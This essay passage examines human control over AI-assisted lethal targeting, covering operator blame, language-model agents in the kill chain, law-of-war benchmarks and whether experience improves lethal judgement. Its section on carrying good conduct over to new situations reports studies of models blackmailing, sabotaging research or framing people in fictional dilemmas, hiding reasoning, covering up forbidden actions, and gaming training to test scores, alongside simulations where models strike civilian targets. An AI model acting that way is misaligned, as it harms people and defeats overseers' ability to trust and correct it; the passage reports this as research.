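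How distant an operator feels from a killing may depend more on what the screen shows than on miles, though people often think of this distance in miles. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, doubts that releasing a weapon from 4,000 miles away can be meaningful. But a drone crew in Nevada that has watched a man play with his children for a week may feel the killing more than an officer ten miles from the van who clicks on a red icon marked "hostile courier". If so, designers can reduce the distance by showing the scene instead of the icon. Stronger feelings would not necessarily improve the decision, since Arkin's evidence from Iraq linked anger to misconduct.

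Skills can also fade. French and Lindsay worry about officers who no longer make hard decisions, and the US Senate has taken up a similar concern. Its draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association. The effect might take years to appear. An analyst who built files by hand for a decade can recognise one with too little evidence. A successor who arrived after the software may only ever have approved files, which teaches him little unless somebody tells him which approvals were wrong. That feedback is often missing because nobody visits the site of the strike to identify who was killed.

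These mechanisms could affect conscientious officers as well as lazy ones. They differ from automation bias, which experimenters have measured, because an operator who distrusts the software may still lack the time or evidence to act on that distrust.

### Blame for the nearest person

When an approved strike goes wrong, the operator may take the blame for a decision she hardly made. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

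One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and these blocked the replacement water. No indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the reactor's water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

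Most of the public blame for the accident went to the operators. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse. But managers had known about the filter trouble for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

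Riesen hoped that autonomous weapons would spread blame among engineers, testers and commanders. Elish's account suggests that an operator who remains anywhere near the weapon will receive much of the blame. Her commander may resent a refusal on an ordinary day, and after a disaster the public will ask why she approved. This is a problem for anyone who wants a human in the loop mainly so that somebody can answer for the deaths. An officer who had 72 seconds and a misleading file can be punished, but she cannot explain the decision as Ramos explained his. The arrangement may also suit the people who bought the system, because her signature draws attention away from them.

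Three Mile Island also counts against simply giving operators more authority. The control room operators could override the automatic system, and they did, but they lacked accurate information.

### Software agents that search and interpret

The mechanisms described so far apply to software that detects and ranks. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that software agents built on large language models take over more of the work that makes human judgement matter. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses other tools and sensors to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. A commander might type that there is probably a hostage in one of several trucks and ask the agent to find out which. Earlier systems could pursue only goals that somebody had programmed or trained into them.

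Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, identifies four features that make these agents attractive for combining intelligence and managing a battle. Applied to an order to find rocket couriers, they might work like this:

| Feature | What the agent might do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends a drone for a second look at the van, then stops searching | When the evidence is sufficient, and when to consult a person |
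| Interpretation | Treats an informant's "delivery man" and a phone record as the same person | What vague or conflicting reports mean |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Breaks the order into steps and puts repeat visitors to launch sites first | What the order amounts to in practice |
| Memory | Accepts a weaker match because a similar van carried rockets last month | Which past cases are relevant, and how much certainty is enough |

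Programmers could require the agent to consult a person at certain points. But Davidovic argues that if a language model interprets the requirement, the model still partly determines when those points have arrived.

Davidovic requires, at minimum, that human judgement form part of the explanation and justification of the outcome, though a person need not make every decision in the targeting cycle. If somebody asks why the force struck this van and not another, a person's judgement should be among the first reasons given. It is not enough that the strike depended on a person's click. Processing intelligence largely determines which target a force hits, so if an AI agent does the searching and interpreting, human approval explains too little of the outcome.

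Davidovic uses the case of a prosecutor to answer the objection that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but withholds a video that gives the suspect an alibi. She charges him, although he is innocent. The officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

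The comparison is good, but prosecutors depended on the police, and commanders on analysts, long before software agents existed. The commander's own judgement may have explained just as little of the decision then. But a human analyst had exercised judgement earlier, and the agent replaces him. That matters a great deal to someone who wants human judgement behind every killing, while someone who cares only about correct decisions would first want to know whether the agent or the analyst leaves out more evidence against killing the target.

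The prosecutor would also have been in a different position if she had found the video herself. An operator with her own live picture of the van might see the boy climb in and hold fire. Her judgement would then have saved a van that the agent had put forward for attack. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where the agent controls everything the operator sees.

Other objectors say that human judgement enters when people develop and test the agent, or when they supervise it. Davidovic thinks that developers' intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike once the agent has rewritten its own plan several times. Supervision is difficult because the agent makes so many small decisions that only another AI system could follow them in real time. People would then be checking whether the second system worked properly, and years of deciding whom to attack may be poor preparation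 for that.

Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents for this work. In its AI strategy of January 2026, however, the Pentagon promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its innovation unit then offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends better testing and fixed safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. She also warns that where human judgement has become ineffective, insisting on it is "window dressing" that distracts from measures that might work.

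### What a real review would need

Defenders of human review can answer that most of this describes bad procedure. If officers have too many files, the force can hire more officers. If the screen hides the evidence, engineers can redesign it. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Congress asking that a person approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". From the mechanisms above, one can work out what that would involve:

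- Reviewers need time to read the file and look at the scene. That means limiting the number of files per shift, since any time spent on one comes out of another.
- They need information that the software neither selected nor summarised, such as a live picture or a report from someone nearby.
- They need authority to refuse. A refusal has to stop the strike, and nobody should be able to get round it by sending the file to a more obliging colleague.
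- They must not suffer for refusing. A commander who ranks reviewers by how many targets they clear has imposed a penalty, even if no regulation mentions one.

A force could check whether its review process works by slipping in files it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. The exercise would also give reviewers practice and feedback on their mistakes.

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on July 17, 2026, covers part of this list. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a guarantee that a person will decide on, or at least meaningfully oversee, every strike in which an AI-enabled weapon is meant to kill. The bill's wording is "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the "or"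 means that a person who only supervises might satisfy it.

The bill is more specific about information. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the requirement would last five years and the second source must not be "generated exclusively by AI". A report an analyst drafted with help from the same software might pass that test, even though it would repeat the software's omissions.

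### Whether the speed survives

Suppose software proposes 600 targets a day and a proper review takes half an hour. The reviews take 300 hours a day, which requires 25 officers on twelve-hour shifts. A rich country can afford that. If each review also needs half an hour of fresh drone video, the force must keep about 13 drones in the air around the clock just for checking, which is harder than hiring the officers. Each target also waits half an hour for its review, however many officers the force hires.

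The wait for review matters more for some targets than for others. If software finds an ammunition depot in an hour instead of four days, half an hour of review leaves nearly all of the time saved. The van is on its open road for only twenty minutes each morning, but officers can study the file the night before and make only the final check in the morning. There is no time for any of this when a missile is heading for a ship, and the House bill exempts missile defence. A force can therefore meet the four conditions and still keep much of the speed that software brings to searching. But if it buys Lattice, the software that the defence company Anduril advertises as turning data into decisions "at scales and speeds beyond human capacity", for that purpose, it has to give up either some of the speed or the review.

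The retired Army general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company, want humans to exercise judgement before an attack begins, so that approvals don't slow autonomous weapons down. In Small Wars Journal they imagine a commander who lets an autonomous system attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour, within set boundaries and confidence thresholds. They think this could be meaningful human judgement, whereas a final click by an operator who has been awake for 18 hours may be only "a ritual". They also argue that an enemy may not accept the same delays, so a rigid approval rule could lead to American deaths and weaken deterrence.

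They also doubt that a final human check always improves the decision. A retired general recalled that the Army could pass a tank gunner as ready for battle if he told friend from foe on 80% of flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. If a gunner and a machine with those scores judged the same 1,000 vehicles and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree about roughly 207 of them, and the machine would be right about 198 of those. A gunner who always overruled the machine when they disagreed would introduce about twenty errors for each one he corrected. But the flash cards test only recognition, so they do not show which would be better at deciding whether to spare a correctly identified courier with a boy beside him.

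Wesley and Poynton accept that the rules should depend on the risk, with the strictest human review for systems that operate in populated areas or select human targets. Their proposal suits tanks in open country much better than vans in a city. They would also ban outright any system whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct. A commander's limits can replace a later review only if the system follows them as the commander intended. The ban may therefore cover some of the agents the Pentagon now wants, if Davidovic is right about how software agents reinterpret their orders.

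## Whether current AI systems lack moral judgement

Wesley and Poynton's figures concern software that recognises vehicles, while Davidovic worries about software that interprets orders. The claim that AI lacks moral judgement means something different in each case. An image-recognition model turns pixels into a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score, so its output could not contain a moral view. A language model can process the whole file on the rocket courier's van and produce a summary and a discussion of whether a strike would be proportionate.

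Armed forces already use both, for example in Maven, which now includes Claude. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon was reportedly using AI in its war with Iran to recommend hundreds of targets and to evaluate whether attacking them was legal.

### How well software recognises a target

According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, human analysts correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time. Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time in good weather and, as the Brennan Center notes, only about 30% in snow. Those figures are now out of date. The experimental algorithms that Wesley and Poynton mention reached about 98.8%, but on different tasks, so the difference from Maven's 60% does not measure progress.

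A program with high accuracy can still flag many wrong targets. Suppose it recognises 98% of the vans that carry rockets and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In a city with 10,000 vans, ten of them carrying rockets, it will flag about ten vans with rockets and 200 without, so roughly 95% of the flagged drivers are innocent. An analyst with the same error rates would do no better, but could not look at all 10,000 vans.

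Recognising an object also does not establish what people use it for. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the building was inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated it from the compound between 2013 and 2016. Whatever caused the strike, a person or program using a 2012 image could have described the building accurately and still put a school on a target list.

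Detection models therefore lack moral judgement in all three senses. Better accuracy would not change that, though it would give whoever does the judging better facts. The premise that AI systems lack moral judgement is in serious doubt only for language models.

### Advice that people rate as highly as an ethicist's

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from ordinary Americans and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. People rated the model's advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from either source. But the model may have seen some of the columns in training, and the raters had no special knowledge of ethics.

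Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with both problems. They tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release, and gave it one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. None of them knew which advice came from the machine. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, ratings of the two sources differed by about a tenth of a point, a gap that chance could easily explain. When raters had to choose, they picked the model's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to establish a preference.

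These ratings may partly reflect good writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explains much of ChatGPT's apparent advantage over undergraduates in an earlier comparison. Imitating Appiah's style reduces this problem but does not remove it. Giving useful advice about a family quarrel also differs from reaching a correct moral judgement about a strike. Appiah's readers can ignore bad advice, and they mostly describe their own situation honestly.

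In life-and-death cases, models sometimes share people's priorities but give them different weight. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked a range of language models, including several versions of GPT-4o, whom a driverless car should spare if it cannot spare everyone. It measured how much a characteristic changes the chance of being spared, with 0 meaning no difference. Obeying the law counted for 0.4 among people and 0.8 among the GPT-4o models, while being young rather than old counted for 0.5 among people and only 0.2 among those models. A model that gives so much weight to obeying the law might be quick to discount the life of a civilian who had once helped the rocket unit.

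Priorities can also change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas moved between versions towards accepting harm to some people for a better total outcome. An army that tested the old version and then installed the new one would get different moral advice, perhaps without anyone having decided to change it.

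### Tests on the law of war

Three studies are closer to the decision about the van. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn passages from American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to plan military action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war in which a language model controlled all six countries.

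| Test | What the models had to do | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | Choose the correct statement of a rule from three | 95.4% correct | 81.1% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Plan an action that respects the law | Complied 92.0% of the time | Complied 31.0% of the time |
| Drinkall | Choose actions over 14 turns, including strikes | Attacked a civilian target in 16.7% of simulations | Attacked one in 66.7% |

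The multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows the rules. One describes an attack on a valuable target that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacking force takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to tell whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is what the commander has to decide. Even the stronger models did worse on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

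In the planning test, the models had to apply the rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. All three now have successors. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations across the nine models, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The models mostly broke a rule because they failed to notice that it applied, and seldom after noticing it. The better models tended to misjudge proportionality when several military aims competed, while the small ones sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected.

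The small models matter because a drone that has lost contact with its base can use only the software it carries. Li and colleagues ran three of them on a laptop and then compressed them, as an engineer might to fit them into a weapon. Compression reduced the worst model's compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even so, the small models usually took longer than the five seconds the test allowed for an urgent decision. A drone is therefore unlikely to carry the model that gives a headquarters good legal advice.

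Three language models scored the test, and all three were also among the nine being tested, which weakens the results. They followed checklists written by experts in military law, which limits favouritism, but a checklist for proportionality depends on somebody's view of how to weigh lives. The 92% also doesn't show whether Claude was better or worse than a competent officer. That would require giving officers the same scenarios, and Arkin would expect some of them to do badly.

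Drinkall's simulations show that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it. GPT-4o had one of the two highest scores on the multiple-choice test, yet it attacked at least one civilian target in about a third of its simulations. The menu of 30 possible actions explicitly named a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering among the targets. The average number of civilian deaths associated with the models' strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

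Those percentages make the behaviour look more frequent than it was. Six countries choosing up to three actions on each of 14 turns make as many as 252 choices in a simulation. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 strikes on civilian targets, or about one choice in 170. In a real air campaign, one strike on a refugee camp in every 170 decisions would still be intolerable. The three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, are also old, so the result is better evidence that a model can act against what it knows than of how often current models do so.

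### From a written scenario to a live target

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the ethics of language models and found that most check whether a model's verdicts match people's on carefully prepared cases. Preparing a case already takes some moral judgement. If the text states that a boy has climbed into the van, its writer has already noticed him, recognised that he matters and identified him as a child. The operator watching the drone video has to do all of this, and the boy may be visible for only two seconds.

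Real intelligence is also incomplete. Li and colleagues deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in their scenarios, and the models' performance fell sharply. In another version, they replaced facts with contradictory reports from apparently reliable sources. These tests are more realistic than a tidy description, but deleting sentences at random is a milder test than an enemy's deliberate deception. A rocket unit that wants to protect its courier will hide the facts that identify him and supply others that point to the baker.

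Errors of fact and errors of judgement add up. Suppose a system identifies drivers correctly 90% of the time, and reaches the right verdict in 92% of the cases where its facts are right. It then gets both right in only about 83% of its decisions. Even a perfect score on written dilemmas would raise that only to 90%. The same limit applies to people, as the Kabul strike team showed, so it is not a reason to prefer the operator. But nobody should take a good score on written dilemmas as evidence that a system is ready to choose targets.

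### Cases that nobody prepared it for

The second sense of moral judgement is the ability to handle cases that whoever wrote the rules did not foresee. This requires telling morally relevant details, such as the boy's presence, from irrelevant ones, such as the colour of his jacket. Researchers can test whether a system disregards irrelevant details by rewriting a dilemma without changing anything morally important.

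van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Four models judged the original posts and rewritten versions. When the rewriting changed a trivial detail or removed a sentence, the verdict changed 7.5% of the time, which is about as often as the models disagreed with themselves on identical text. When it kept the events but changed who was telling the story, for instance from "I" to "the main person", the verdict changed 24.3% of the time. The instructions mattered even more. The researchers moved them, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, and found that verdicts under these differently structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

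Suppose the file on the van includes an informant's statement, "I saw him load the crates." An analyst may rewrite it as "A source observed the subject loading crates." These results suggest that this change could sometimes alter the model's verdict on the driver, most likely in a borderline case. People respond to framing too, and we cannot say that an operator would be more consistent without running the same test on people. But one model may review thousands of files, so a quirk in how it reads the passive voice affects all of them.

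A later paper, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), gave four models 262 paraphrased problems, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first, and detected no reliable change in their choices. This is compatible with the earlier result, in which trivial rewording also made little difference but changing the narrator made the models' judgements less stable.

Training a model to be more consistent may not improve its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to give the same answer when the order of presentation changed. When each party to the same conflict told the story in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling it 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after. It also became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem, doing so in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Suppose an officer types "Confirm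 that the courier is a lawful target." This wording assumes that the man is a courier. If he is not, a model that accepts the assumption will answer confidently and consistently about the wrong man.

### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

Anthropic has tried to teach models moral reasoning that they can apply beyond the cases in their training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, began with Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time.

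The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations. Misconduct fell only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. The best training material was conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, even though these were quite different from the test. After training on a small set of these conversations, the model did as well on the fictional dilemmas as it had after 28 times as much training on cases like those dilemmas. It also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

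This is some evidence against the view that a machine can handle only what its programmers foresaw. Nobody gave the model a rule about each temptation, and explaining why an action was wrong worked better than demonstrating the right one. McDowell might see this as closer to how people learn. Another weakness of training directly on test-like cases was that it improved the test score without reducing misconduct in separate audits. An army that trained a model on its own certification exam could wrongly conclude from a higher score that the model's conduct had improved.

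But the experiment tested whether an AI would commit blackmail, not whether it could weigh a boy's life against a rocket attack. A model might never misbehave in such tests and still judge proportionality poorly. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct depended partly on the role it took itself to be playing, so a military system that uses the model under another name would need its own tests.

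Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since only some kinds of training carry over to new situations and developers cannot yet predict how far a given kind will. War is very different from the conversations in which these models learned to behave, so it is a bad place to discover whether their training carries over.

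### A drone with moral weights

Sir David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks engineers should nevertheless build moral constraints into weapons. In 2014 he chaired a commission that judged it impossible to program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from a June 2026 talk, he explains that recent AI has changed his mind. He expects people to have less and less time to approve individual attacks, for example when a swarm of drones approaches a warship, and he thinks a treaty banning autonomous weapons is unrealistic.

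Omand starts from the questions an operator has to answer now: whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, what the strike would achieve, how many civilians it would harm, and whether there is time to wait. He calls these "weighted trade-offs between competing values". Commanders would set the weights, the weapon would apply them, and a log would record them so that investigators could later see the weight given to a civilian life.

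In a simplified example, a commander might give 10 points for stopping a rocket courier and subtract 8 for each expected civilian death. The drone is 90% sure that the driver is a courier, and expects 0.2 deaths among passers-by. The strike scores 9 for the courier, minus 1.6 for the passers-by, minus 0.8 for the 10% chance that the driver is a civilian. The total is 6.6, so the drone may fire. When the boy gets in, the total falls to −1.4 and the drone holds fire. If the commander had given 14 points for a courier, the total with the boy in the van would be 2.2, and the drone would kill him.

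So the boy's life depends on a number that somebody chose before he appeared. This was also true of the table in Arkin's ethical governor, and to a degree it is true of any order given in advance. The advantage of Omand's version is that a trained system could consider more circumstances than a table can. It could also compare firing now with waiting for the boy to get out, if it could estimate the chance of losing the van.

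But adding up points is a poor model of some of the law. The rule of distinction forbids attacking civilians however useful their deaths would be, whereas in a sum, a large enough military benefit can outweigh any harm. Designers would have to treat distinction as a fixed limit and add up points only to judge proportionality. They would also have to decide whose weights to use. Dichter and Yaalon were both experienced, yet they would have entered different numbers for the Gaza meeting. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes the same difficulty in MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from an ethicist's verdicts. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it predicted what its own trainer would advise.

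Omand says the commander who set the weights would be accountable for mistakes. The log would be better than trying to reconstruct what a frightened soldier was thinking. It would record the weights and the estimates, but the important question in Minab or Kabul would have been why somebody mistook a school or an aid worker for a military target. A commander can justify the figure of 8 points per civilian without knowing why the drone counted no civilians.

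### What no test score could settle

Omand does not claim that his drone would be a moral agent, so he leaves the third sense of moral judgement to people. Purves and his co-authors hold that killing requires acting for the right reasons, and their objection applies even if the machine chooses perfectly. Raising a model's score from 92% to 100% would therefore not answer them. Skerker and colleagues would still deny that soldiers have given such a machine permission to kill them, and Sparrow would still ask who had acknowledged the driver as a person.

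The possibility of moral judgement is harder to dismiss in a language model than in a radar-guided gun, because a language model can give reasons for its advice. Asked why it advised holding fire, it can reply that the boy had done nothing to lose his protection. But the stated reason may have had nothing to do with the advice. Lindsey reports that one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much more capable than its predecessors of solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an inquiry could not rely on the written explanation.

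Researchers might learn more by looking inside the model. They could find whatever in the network represents the boy, suppress it, and see whether the advice changes to "fire". If it did, that would show that the boy's presence made the difference. Someone like Cogley, who thinks a machine can have something like guilt without feeling it, would take this as evidence that the model acts for reasons, while someone who thinks reasons require consciousness would take it as evidence only about the mechanism. No result would settle that disagreement.

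It is even harder for a machine to be answerable. The model could give the boy's family a better explanation than Ramos could give his wounded Rangers, and apologise more gracefully. But it would not have to live with what it had done, and the company could replace it with a new version the following week.

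## Whether experience makes people better at lethal moral decisions

Li and colleagues did not give their law-of-war scenarios to officers, so we cannot tell whether an experienced officer would have beaten the best model's 92%. People who want a human to decide often assume that experience would help, but the word covers at least three things. In the case of the rocket courier's van, an operator needs to notice a boy in a blurred picture, know the rules well enough to realise that his presence reopens the question of proportionality, and be willing to refuse when her commander wants the rockets stopped. Experienced people may have one of these abilities without the others, like a sniper who would spot the boy but has never questioned an order, or a military lawyer who knows the Geneva Conventions thoroughly but would miss him.

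### When practice makes intuition trustworthy

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must offer regular cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were usually right. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but found that they mostly agreed.

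Fire commanders meet both conditions. A building that is about to collapse usually gives some sign of it, and the commander soon sees whether it collapses. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, because history is too complicated to offer reliable cues. The experts Philip Tetlock followed for years predicted no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

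People's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was convinced he knew how each would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if the information is bad. The Kabul strike team had eight hours of video that all seemed to fit together.

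Kahneman and Klein compare warfare to poker because in both, the outcome is uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. So people can, at least in principle, learn from experience in war, though how much they learn depends on their job.

A soldier at a checkpoint might stop 200 cars a day. He forms an impression of each driver, searches the car and finds out within minutes whether he was right. After a few months he may well be able to tell a driver with something to hide from one who is nervous because soldiers are pointing guns at him. He gets less practice at deciding when to fire, because few cars carry bombs. But if he shoots the driver of a car that will not stop, he can search the car and find out whether it carried one.

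An analyst who approves strikes from hundreds of miles away can see on a screen that a missile hit the van she targeted. To learn whether the driver was an enemy courier or a baker, she needs someone to identify the body and tell her. His family knows who he was, but if they live in enemy-held territory, she will probably never hear from them. If rocket attacks stop for a week, she may credit the strike, although the rocket unit may only have moved.

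Suppose an operator approves 500 strikes, 50 of them kill the wrong person, and she hears about five of those. She has been right 90% of the time, but it will look to her like 99%. More years of this would make her more confident without making her more accurate. The Kabul team learned of its mistake after 19 days, but it had struck a house in a capital city that the world's press was watching.

The feedback can also be false. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Analysts would be in a similar position if their force recorded every man killed in a strike as an enemy fighter, since each strike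 would seem to confirm their judgement. An analyst may learn more from refusing a strike than from approving one, because later observation can still show that the driver of a suspect vehicle was delivering bread.

Experts can also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another without noticing where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that placed photo interpreters among those who develop real expertise and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly despite their experience. Approving a strike requires both interpreting images and analysing intelligence. An operator who is rightly confident that an image shows a van may feel equally confident, with less reason, about what its driver intends to do.

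Even with good feedback about the facts, a commander cannot learn from the outcome whether stopping the rockets for three days was worth the lives of two passers-by. Dichter and Yaalon could both look back on the same earlier strike that had killed bystanders, and they still disagreed about the next one. People do learn to make better moral judgements through argument, regret and other people's reactions, but what they learn depends a good deal on who those other people are.

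Poor feedback does not justify handing lethal decisions to software. Kahneman and Klein note that anyone building an algorithm to replace human judgement needs a reliable measure of the right answer. An army that does not know whom it killed lacks that measure, so it cannot use its strike records to train a machine either.

### Telling a gun from a wallet

Perceptual skill is the easiest of the three to test, and the best experiments come from police work. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues compared 237 American police officers with 127 civilians in a video game of the kind French and Lindsay describe, where some of the men on screen are armed. Players had 0.85 seconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". The officers were quicker than the civilians and better at telling armed men from unarmed ones. Civilians were more inclined to shoot Black men than white men, while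 officers showed much less of this bias or none. But officers, like civilians, took longer to decide correctly about an unarmed Black man than about an unarmed white one. The officers seem to have had the same stereotype as the civilians but mostly overridden it.

Correll and colleagues then gave 31 officers and 45 civilians only 0.63 seconds, to produce more mistakes. They reported two scores. Let *H* be the share of armed men whom a player shoots, *F* the share of unarmed men, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The threshold for shooting is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a negative value means a leaning towards "shoot". Working backwards from the average scores gives these approximate rates of wrongful shooting:

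| | Unarmed Black men shot | Unarmed white men shot |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 35% | 29% |
| Police officers | 13% | 17% |

Some of this advantage may predate the job, since people with quick reactions may be more likely to join the police. To see what practice does, Correll and colleagues had 58 students play the game twice on one day and twice more 48 hours later. In the second game each day, the students were better at telling guns from other objects, and the racial difference in their threshold disappeared. The first day's improvements were both gone at the start of the second day. Police officers practise for much longer. Denver's recruits spend 72 hours on practical weapons training, and its officers must requalify every three months.

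Among the officers from around the country, better scores correlated only with training in which they searched buildings while live actors attacked with paintballs or similar ammunition. Classroom teaching, the firing range and interactive video showed no such link. The correlation was weak (0.20), but it fits with later advice from Correll's group, reported by CU Boulder (2021), that officers should train while scared and tired, as they will be when it matters.

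The game's designers had already decided how much each mistake mattered, so the game does not test moral judgement. Players lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. They gained 10 for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. Under this scoring, shooting gives the better expected score whenever the chance that the man is armed exceeds one in three. Players who think that threshold is far too low for taking a life can act on their view only by accepting a lower expected score.

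A more realistic experiment came closer to separating mistakes of fact from mistakes of judgement. In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) sent 122 Canadian police officers into a mock block of flats to deal with a drunken man. At one stage he held a knife and threatened to harm himself. Later, after the officer had shot the man, a bystander suddenly pointed a phone at the officer to film. The officers' heart rates peaked at about 150 beats a minute, and 34 of them wrongly used lethal force at least once. Twenty-five mistook the bystander's phone for a weapon and shot the bystander. Fourteen correctly saw the man's knife but misjudged what it justified, and shot him while he was threatening only himself.

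Officers with more training did better overall, but those with longer service did not. Long-serving officers had lower heart rates, so the years may have calmed them without improving their performance. With training and stress held constant, each year of service raised the odds of shooting the man with the knife by 12%, which compounds to a threefold increase over ten years. Each of the eight levels of training raised those odds by 37%. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only fourteen mistakes, and the ten-year increase could plausibly be anything from 1.3 times to nearly eight times. Neither service nor training made a detectable difference to whether an officer shot the bystander. Still, longer-serving officers were more prone to the error that depended less on eyesight, which is a problem for anyone relying on experience.

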